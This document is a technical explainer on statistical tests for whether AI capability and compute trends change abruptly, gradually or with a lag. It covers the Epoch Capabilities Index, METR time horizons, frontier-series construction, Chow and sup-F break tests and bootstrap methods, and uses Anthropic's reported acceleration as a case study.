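# Testing whether AI capability and compute trends change abruptly, gradually or with a lag

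## What it means for an AI trend to change abruptly or late

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with time series of test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and the amount of computation that developers use for training. Forecasters extend these series, and their results depend heavily on whether they assume that the growth rate is fixed, jumped recently, is drifting, or will soon respond to something that happened a year ago. Economists have used statistical tests for such changes for decades, but the AI series are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, fits its two current trend lines for the best models to 10 and 13 data points.

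The question of whether a trend has changed, and since when, usually comes up after the best models have improved faster than before for some months. It came up about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

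Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats. Anthropic's overall speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may also have been unusually slow. This last caveat matters most here, because a ratio of two growth rates is high if the recent rate is high or if the earlier one was low, and only a recent rise would be a new development. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis to settle this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would give other developers a roadmap for going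 faster.

### Three kinds of series, and the log scale

A single test measures a long trend poorly because models soon reach its ceiling. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one score per model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's figure for Anthropic uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version, which includes the company's unreleased models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on the ECI and solved 1% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150 and solved 91%.

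METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which a model's success rate drops to a stated level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It measures an input to progress, whereas the index and the time horizon measure results, so compute is the natural place to look for an earlier cause. Developers rarely publish it, so it usually has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

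For all of these, analysts usually keep only the frontier series, the best value that any model has reached up to each date.

Compute and time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Take a time horizon that doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8. On an ordinary chart the steps get larger and larger. On a scale that counts doublings the values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the points lie on a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity $y$ starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then

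$$\log_2 y = \log_2 y_0 + t/T,$$

which is a straight line in time $t$ with slope $1/T$. A straight line on a log chart therefore means steady exponential growth, and only a steeper line means that the growth rate itself has risen. The difference in slope matters a good deal. The post *METR Time Horizons* compares the original trend, a doubling every 7 months, with one of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. Over a year the slower trend multiplies the horizon by a little over 3 and the faster one by about 11.

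The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, because in its formula each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor. A steady trend in the index therefore appears as a straight line on an ordinary chart without such a conversion.

### Five patterns that can look the same today

Suppose the best AI model's score on an index starts at 100 and rises one point a month. After 18 months, that trend would give a score of 118, but the actual score is 121. At least five paths lead to 121, and they diverge over the next twelve months.

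| Pattern | How the index reached 121 at month 18 | Monthly gain from now on | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend with noise | The newest model happened to land 3 points above an unchanged line | 1 | about 130 |
| Level shift | A single jump of 3 points at month 12 | 1 | 133 |
| Slope change | The monthly gain went from 1 to 1.5 at month 12 | 1.5 | 139 |
| Gradual bend | The monthly gain crept up from 1 to 1.33 over the whole period | 1.33, rising to 1.56 | 138 |
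| Delayed response | Compute growth sped up at month 0 and slowed at month 10; the index follows 12 months behind | 1.5 until month 22, then 1 | 135 |

Noise alone can produce a convincing acceleration. The record on the ECI rose by 5.5 points in the 77 days between GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, a pace of 26 points a year. The next record-setter, Claude Fable 5, added 0.8 points in 47 days, a pace of 6 points a year. All three models lie within two points of the straight line that Epoch AI draws through the period, which climbs by 14 points a year. Someone checking in late April would have found evidence that the pace of progress had doubled, but that evidence would have disappeared by June. Because a record cannot fall, a frontier series also tends to go flat after a lucky high until the line catches up. This takes about three months in the invented example, and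 the flat stretch can be mistaken for a slowdown.

A level shift is a one-time jump after which growth may continue at its old rate. Todd warns of a similar case in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where one strong result may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers cannot sustain. A slope change alters the growth rate itself, so the gap from the old line keeps widening. After a level shift the gap stays at 3 points, while after the slope change it grows from 3 points at month 18 to 9 at month 30.

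The argument over Anthropic is about whether its progress jumped once or sped up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the company's public models alone allow a case for a single jump at its Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. He holds that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to pull away from the earlier trend. That is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from a handful of recent models that outsiders cannot test. The two patterns can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived. These models, which first appeared in September 2024, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

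The pattern can depend on the measure, even for the same models, so a claim that a trend has changed should specify the measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models design machine-learning experiments. They first measured how much less computation a model needs than a human expert to reach the same result. On this measure, the frontier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. They also measured the quality of the final result, regardless of the computation used, and found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

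The gradual bend is the hardest to tell from a slope change. In the table, the two are less than a point apart at month 30, well within ordinary noise, and the gap doesn't reach six points (181 against 175) until month 54. Epoch had the same problem with real data. It tried several smoothly accelerating curves alongside its broken line, and enough of them did well that it could not pin down a growth rate. Bends can also go downward. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits capability into a base component and a reasoning component, each of which speeds up, passes an inflection point and levels off. In that model, the base component passed its inflection point just after September 2024, reasoning would do so soon, and overall capability would then plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. The ECI records up to June 2026 still lie along Epoch's straight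 line, which counts against an early plateau but does little to rule out a later one.

When a trend responds to its cause with a lag, part of its path over the coming year is already set. The index in the table will slow at month 22 because compute growth slowed at month 10. An analyst who knows the lag can predict this, but one who looks only at the index will extend the fast slope to 139. Identifying the cause is difficult. In Anthropic's case, METR said it was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. If that estimate is about right, a forecaster who tracks only compute would miss the main cause.

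### A date or a threshold, a lag or a late discovery

A break is a date at which the parameters of a trend change. A threshold is a value of another variable, such as compute, at which the trend changes. Suppose that growth speeds up once a developer's training runs pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and that one developer gets there in March and another in November. Their pooled results will show a gradual bend when plotted by calendar date but a sharp change when plotted against compute. The distinction also affects forecasts. If the remaining developers stop short of 10²⁶ FLOP, their growth will never speed up, and a model that includes only a break date can't account for that.

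The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models shows the difference in real data, although the switch there depends on the type of model, not the amount of compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, from February 2025, on the slower non-reasoning line, with a score of 137.6. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. The two trends ran side by side for about half a year, so no single date divides them. Such overlaps are rare and valuable, because when compute rises smoothly over time, a break at a date and a threshold in compute fit the same points about equally well.

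A lag is the time between a change in a cause and its effect on capability. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the point when there is enough data to detect it. In the invented example of delayed response, compute growth changes at month 0 and the index responds at month 12, so the lag is 12 months. From month 12, the index rises above its old trend line by another half a point each month. If models typically scatter by two points around the line, the gap equals the scatter at month 16 and is twice as large at month 20. An analyst who becomes convinced at month 20 and counts back to month 0 will report a lag of 20 months, eight of which are detection delay.

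More data can shorten a detection delay but not a true lag. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) studies the detection delay with artificial data in which capabilities suddenly grow twice as fast. Its method fits a line with one break, estimates the date of the break and compares the slopes on either side. Detection came 27% sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Secrecy lengthens the delay for anyone outside the companies. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released.

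### Lines, residuals and the price of a parameter

The basic tool for these tests is the regression line, the straight line $y = a + bt$ that comes closest to the points. The vertical distance from a point to the line is its residual, and the usual method is to choose the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared residuals (RSS). On Epoch's line, GPT-5.3 Codex has a residual of −0.9 points, GPT-5.5 Pro of +1.6 and Claude Fable 5 of +0.5. Residuals that switch sign in no particular order suggest that a straight line suits the data. A long run of points below the line followed by a long run above it suggests that the real trend has a jump or a bend.

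Because the points scatter, another sample would have given a somewhat different line. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which excludes 1, the value for no change, but growth could have risen by half or nearly tripled. The dates of changes also tend to be uncertain. Epoch AI places an acceleration in April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

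A line with a break in it will always fit at least as well as a line without one, because it has more freedom to follow the points, including their noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) puts a price on that freedom. Apart from a constant, for $n$ points and $k$ estimated parameters,

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k \ln n,$$

and the lower value wins. A straight line has two parameters, and a connected line with one break has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. Epoch had 17 frontier points, so each extra parameter cost $\ln 17$, or about 2.8. The broken line scored 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight one, which means that it won by 3.4 after paying a penalty of nearly 5.7. But the BIC ranks only the candidates that an analyst enters, and Epoch's comparison did not include a smooth exponential curve. The result favours a break over no change; whether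 it was a break or a bend remains open.

These distinctions determine the order of the analysis. An analyst first prepares the data, because the choice of AI models and measurement scale can create a bend or hide one, and then tests the past record for a break. Monitoring for new changes comes next and needs stricter rules, because someone who checks after every release will eventually see a chance run of results that looks like a change. If the past record contains a change, threshold and switching models can help show what it depends on. The analyst then estimates the lag from compute to capability, separately from the delay in detecting a change, and makes the forecast last because it carries the uncertainty of every earlier step.

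## Choosing the data and the scale

The analysis starts with the choice of units, because the same progress can look like a jump in one unit and a slowdown in another. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI model completes each step independently with probability $p$. The model then finishes the task with probability $p^{50}$. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing the task from about 0.5% to about 60%.

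Now let the error rate per step halve every six months, with no sudden change at any point.

| Month | Errors per step | Success on 5-step tasks | Success on 50-step tasks | Task length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 6 | 5% | 77% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 12 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 18 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 24 | 0.625% | 97% | 73% | 111 steps |

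Progress seems to slow from the start on the 5-step tasks but to speed up on the 50-step tasks, where gains grow from 7 percentage points in the first half-year to 25 in the third. The values in the last column double every six months, so they form a straight line on a log scale. The formula underestimates real models, which can notice and repair mistakes, but small gains in reliability that barely affect results on short tasks do tend to affect results on long ones.

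### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

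Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. An arithmetic test that gives credit only when every digit is right behaves like the 50-step task. When they scored answers by their distance from the correct string of digits, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that small models beat chance on tests with enough questions. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

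This explains the jumps, but they still matter, since someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate performance, a hard metric such as the error on a test dataset, from capabilities, the problems that a model can solve. In their account, performance rises continuously, while capabilities can appear abruptly. Even so, they consider most thresholds gradual. For example, language models' ability to write coherent text improved rapidly but continuously.

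Later work suggests that the scoring rule only partly explains sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under smooth scoring rules. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained the same small models from many random starting points. Some runs learned the task and others failed. The mix of outcomes shifted smoothly with scale, but a researcher who trains only one model per size can easily see a jump. The same problem affects any frontier series, because developers release one version of each large model and outsiders don't know how a second training run would have turned out.

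These results are compatible, because a strict scoring rule can exaggerate a jump that also has a real cause in training. By 2026 the same problem had also affected measurements of growth rates. In the TasteVal tests, for example, only one of the two measures accelerated.

### How the ECI joins separate tests

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

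$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI score), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%, which a model reaches when its capability equals the difficulty.

A benchmark's slope determines how sudden progress looks on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the ECI should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so an analyst who had only ARC-AGI would report an abrupt improvement.

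Few models have taken all the tests, so the method links them through the tests they share. Suppose one model has taken an easy and a medium test, and a stronger model has taken the medium and a hard one. The medium test shows how far apart the two models are, and their other scores then place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. It used 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so a steady upward trend in the index has to come from the scores.

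The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so its results stay the same if every model and every benchmark gains ten points, or if all the differences double and all the slopes halve. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A growth rate of 14 points a year has no meaning outside that convention, but the ratio of 14 points a year to 6 would be the same with any other pair of anchors.

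A single number also leaves out specialisation. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore favour Claude slightly, even if no model changed.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR fits the same kind of curve to each model's successes and failures, but it measures the difficulty of a task directly, by the time $t$ that skilled humans need for it:

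$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The estimated $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the exponent is zero at $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon, or 3.4 doublings. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over those doublings, so $\beta$ is about 0.4. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third.

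The unit depends on the people METR times. If they all took twice as long, every horizon would double, which would raise the whole line on a log scale without changing its slope. But if METR timed a faster or slower group on the new, longer tasks than on the old ones, the series would contain a shift unrelated to AI.

Capability scores and time horizons agree closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line between its capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. The line explained 85% of the variation in the remaining models. Converted to the ECI scale, the fit gives about 4.5 points per doubling of the horizon, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives roughly 5. At 5 points per doubling, an index that rises by 14 points a year implies a time horizon that doubles about every four months, so the straight line on one chart and the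 exponential curve on the other describe the same trend.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two series were independent, because they share data. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

### The objection that AI capability has no good y-axis

Critics of both measures argue that neither can show whether AI capability is accelerating. A claim of acceleration assumes that the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 130 to 140, but test scores mainly show which model is better, not by how much. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. Measured in hours, that one update was a greater advance than all earlier progress since the first computers. On the ECI, the same update gained 5 points, about four months of progress at the recent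 rate.

The index's distances come from the sigmoid, which measures them in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. A rise from 88% to 95% therefore counts as more than three times the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 57%. The two gains would be equal if Epoch used a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fits the benchmark scores about as well. In the table for the 50-step example, the half-yearly gains in log-odds are 2.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9, so a sigmoid would turn an apparent take-off into a slowdown, although reliability improved at a constant rate throughout.

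Critics also argue that the choice of tests could make progress appear to accelerate. Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 many of these have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In METR's task set, the easy tasks are mostly single short actions and the hard ones are longer projects. The best models moved from the first kind to the second at around the time that their progress picked up, and the same gain in reliability raises success rates more on longer tasks. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore both bend upwards in 2024 because of the tests, in which case the time horizon wouldn't confirm the acceleration in the ECI.

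One critic reran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. That fits the argument but does not establish it, because the slope parameter is meant to correct for such differences and may have done so. WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, as the critics would expect. But Epoch AI suggests that the lack of acceleration could also be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little chance of detecting a break.

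For an abrupt break, calculus answers much of the first argument. Suppose a trend's slope changes from $b_1$ to $b_2$ at some date, and the true measure of capability is some smooth, increasing function $f(y)$ of the index $y$. The slopes just before and after the break are then $f'(y)\,b_1$ and $f'(y)\,b_2$. Their ratio is still $b_2/b_1$, so a doubling of the growth rate remains a doubling on any such scale. But the right choice of $f$ can completely straighten a gradual bend.

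This defence is weaker in practice, because with a dozen noisy points an analyst has to estimate each slope over a year or more, and $f'(y)$ can change a good deal in that time. It also fails if the scale has a kink, and the argument about the tests is that it does.

Another reply is that no measurement scale meets the critics' standard from the outset. Gas and electrical-resistance thermometers agree exactly only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree, and engineers keep a scale if it predicts something they need. The ECI does fairly well by that standard. The combined score in the *Rosetta Stone* study explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 62% for the median of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Epoch AI also calls the scale linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The data do not establish that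 stronger claim, because it depends on the assumed sigmoid.

Researchers could check this directly by recomputing the index from a fixed set of older tests and seeing whether the break remains, although few recent models have useful scores on those tests. Until someone does this, the critics' case is much stronger against claims about general AI capability than against claims about particular skills. Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the tasks directly. Epoch AI likewise warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up.

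### Four ways to build a frontier series

Epoch AI's data from September 2026 cover more than 200 models, but only 23 of them set a record among reasoning or non-reasoning models. An analyst has to decide which models to keep and how to treat the time between them. Epoch prepared its data in four ways.

| Method | What it keeps | Between GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025, 150.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (18 November, 153.1) |
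|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Two points and nothing between them |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with or without a record | Any main release in the gap, even if it scored lower |
| Daily maximum | The current record, repeated every day | 150.3 every day, then a jump |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line from each record to the next | A steady climb, with 151.7 on 28 October |

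The list of named releases includes models that scored below the existing record, such as Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, so it is less prone to lucky scores. But it depends on what companies choose to call a main release, and it leaves out other developers. The interpolated value for 28 October 2025 depends on a model that came out three weeks later, so nobody could have computed it at the time. Interpolation is therefore suitable for studying the past but not for live monitoring.

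Any series of records over-represents lucky scores, and its errors depend on each other. Suppose four models arrive a month apart with true capabilities of 100, 101, 102 and 103, and measurement errors of +3, −1, 0 and +1. Their scores are then 103, 100, 102 and 104. Only the first and last are records, and both are too high. A line through them rises by a third of a point a month, although the true rate is one point. The running maximum is 103, 103, 103 and 104, with errors of +3, +2, +1 and +1. The first model's error also affects the next two months, but ordinary regression assumes that errors are independent.

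Repeating values every day makes this worse. The 13 records of the reasoning frontier become 636 daily values with no new information. A standard formula that treats each day as an independent observation would make the trend look about seven times as precise as it does with the 13 records.

An early record that is high by chance flattens the first part of a trend and makes the later part look like an acceleration. This could matter for the non-reasoning trend, which begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4's record of 126.2 stood for 352 days. Epoch AI's table gives that score a wide 90% interval, from 120.8 to 130.1, and a second version of GPT-4, released three months later, scores only 121.9. If the first version had also scored 121.9, a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated January 2024 would have counted as a record too. Refitting the line with these changes gives a slope of 8.4 points a year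 instead of 6.4. Reasoning models would then have progressed 1.7 times as fast as non-reasoning models instead of 2.2 times, so the acceleration remains, but a good part of its size depends on one early score.

The number of competitors has a similar effect. If several models have the same true capability and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 5 will score 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 will score 3.7 too high. If the field grows from 5 to 20 such models, the record rises by an average of 1.4 points even though capability has not improved.

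Uneven gaps between releases can look like changes in the rate of progress, even when every score is exact. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by one point every month, but the developer releases models only at month 0, at month 12, and then monthly until month 24. The daily maximum shows no growth for a year, then a jump of 12 points, then steady growth. Daily interpolation between releases recovers the true straight line. A regression on the record-setting releases also gets the slope right, but 13 of its 14 points come from the second year, so that year has far more influence on the result once the scores contain noise.

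This is close to what happened, since GPT-4 held the record for a long time before reasoning models began setting a new one about every 53 days. Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data, so cadence alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration. All four series use the same scores, so this check would not reveal errors in them. A model may also have finished training months before its release date, which matters for estimates of the lag.

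### Floors, ceilings and revised scores

A benchmark provides little information about models that solve almost none of it or almost all of it. On ARC-AGI, a model that rises from 165 to 175 on the ECI should improve its score from about 98.4% to 99.8%, a difference that noise can easily hide. A rise from 140 to 150 should add 47 percentage points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling, fall between 10% and 90%.

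The rescaling corrects for a test's own floor and ceiling. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, so a raw score of 40% is 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Faulty questions lower the ceiling. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. That puts the ceiling at 57%, so GPT-5's raw score of 27% becomes about 47%. Without the correction, the best models would level off at 57%, and an analyst might mistake that plateau for a slowdown in AI.

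The floor also affects the newest part of the scale, because a benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when almost every model scores near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Recent models' scores are uncertain too. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, is well inside that interval, so it is unclear which model is better.

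Scores can also change after a model's release. Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. Epoch has also changed its scoring rules. An older version of the index scored each setting of a model separately, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 144. The current version uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, and o3 now scores 147.1. The increase equals more than two months of progress at the recent rate. Using the highest score also favors models that evaluators have tested in more settings.

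Such revisions can change an estimated growth rate even when the models themselves have not changed. In the older edition, the index rose from 140.8 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.4 points a year. In the September 2026 edition, o1 has 142.7, and the rate over the same period is 11.5 points a year. Comparing a newer model's score from one edition with an older model's score from another can therefore create a break that exists in neither edition. The remedy is to save every edition, run the whole test within a single one, and repeat it on the others to check whether the break remains.

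## Testing for a break of unknown date

A break test compares a single trend through all the data with two trends, one before some date and one after it. The comparison is easy if the analyst knows the date independently of the data, but much harder if the analyst searches the data for it, which is how people usually come to suspect a break in AI progress.

The overall record on the ECI is a good test case. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, 18 models set a record, from GPT-4 (126.19, March 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (162.48, June 2026). Five came out before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The other 13 are all reasoning models.

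### A test for a known date

The standard test dates from 1960 and carries the name of the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst first fits one line to all $n$ points and records the sum of squared residuals, $\text{RSS}_0$. Separate lines before and after the suspected date then give a smaller sum, $\text{RSS}_1$. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_1)/k}{\text{RSS}_1/(n-m)},$$

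where $k$ is the number of parameters that may change (here two, the level and the slope) and $m$ is the number of parameters in the broken model (here four). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the bottom is the scatter that remains. If nothing changed, $F$ should be around 1.

Fitting one line to all 18 ECI records gives an RSS of 166.7. Fitting separate lines to the first five and the last 13 gives 4.6 and 14.7, for a total of 19.3. So $F = (147.4/2)/(19.3/14)$, which is about 53. If there were no break and the analyst had fixed the date in advance, $F$ would exceed 3.7 only 5% of the time.

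That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chose to test September 2024 after seeing progress pick up around then. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, also warn that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date. In the ECI records, for example, a Chow test for a break in May 2024, four months before the first reasoning model, gives an $F$ of 32.

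### Searching over every date

Richard Quandt's answer, also from 1960, was to compute the statistic at every possible date and keep the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out the general theory in 1993, and the result is usually known as the sup-F test:

$$\sup F = \max_{\tau} F(\tau).$$

The search has to leave out dates near either end, where one of the two lines would rest on almost no data. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding 15% of the sample at each end. With 18 records, that means at least three on each side. These are the values around the peak:

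| First model on the second line | Release date | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 35 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 53 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 4 |

The largest value falls on the first reasoning model, although the calculation uses only dates and scores.

The maximum of many $F$ values tends to be large even when nothing has changed, so it needs a higher threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the 5% critical value for two changing parameters as 11.72. The statistic in that paper is twice $F$ in this case, so the threshold for $F$ is about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a known date in a large sample.

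Even that can be too lenient. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) tested a popular claim that the growth trend of the US economy had broken after the war. The standard table gave a threshold of 3.1 for the $F$ statistic. Simulations of an unbroken trend fitted to the same data raised the threshold to 5.5 for a date in the middle of the sample, because the usual formula was inaccurate for a series in which each quarter depends on the last. Allowing for a search over all dates raised it to 10.2. The largest $F$ in the real data was 6.14. In such a search, an unbroken trend would produce an $F$ that large more than 40% of the time, although the standard table would count it as strong evidence of a break.

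Christiano's method, the bootstrap, replaces the table with simulation. In outline, the version that Boldea and Hall describe runs as follows:

1. Fit a single unbroken line and save its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, for example by flipping its sign at random, and add the results back to the line. This creates an artificial series with realistic scatter and no break.
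3. Run the whole search on the artificial series and record the largest $F$.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and see how often the artificial series beat the real one.

They recommend doing this even where published critical values exist, and Hansen's example shows why. He tested about 50 years of quarterly US GDP for a break in a seven-parameter model and got a p-value of 0.008 from the published distribution but 0.106 from a bootstrap. That series had about 200 observations, more than ten times as many as the ECI frontier. The published tables also assume that the explanatory variables have a stable distribution, which the calendar date in a trend line does not. The value of 5.9 is therefore only a rough guide for AI trends.

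An $F$ of 53 exceeds all of these thresholds, but it is mostly due to GPT-4. Without that model, the other 17 records give an $F$ of 7.1 in September 2024, which is close enough to the threshold that the result depends on the choice of method. The two slopes also differ less. The four remaining early records, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, rise by 11.5 points a year, and the reasoning models rise by 14.2. The remaining evidence of a break is a level shift of almost five points in September.

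So the evidence for a slope change rests mainly on the year after GPT-4, when the record hardly changed. Either progress was slow and then sped up, or GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that they took a year to match it.

### More than one break

Older data could help decide between these, but they also complicate the question. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021. In that edition, the record rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher to 125.8 for GPT-4 in 15 months, about 17 points a year. Over the next 352 days it rose by 0.8 points. If these scores are right, the 2024 acceleration was a return to an earlier pace. But the scores are very uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for pre-2023 models.

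Tests for a single break can easily miss a trend that is fast, then slow, then fast again. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, give the example of two breaks with identical first and third regimes. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual remedy in 1998. It begins by testing the hypothesis of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, typically five. If that hypothesis is rejected, the analyst tests one break against two by looking for a further break inside each segment, then two against three, and stops at the first failure to reject. Because each step adds another chance of a false alarm, Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of five tests to keep the overall error rate below 5%.

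The procedure needs more data than the AI series have. With at least three records per segment, five breaks would use up all 18 records on the ECI, and each line would be fitted to only three points. It is feasible, however, to look for a second break among the 13 reasoning models. The largest $F$ there is 3.8, in October 2025, when the slope goes from 14 to 18 points a year. This is below even 5.9, so the records up to June 2026 support only one break. METR also dates Anthropic's speed-up from October 2025, so it is a natural date to keep checking.

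### The acceleration of April 2024

The best-known estimate of the 2024 break comes from a different method, segmented regression, which fits two lines that have to meet:

$$y = a + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\, t - \tau).$$

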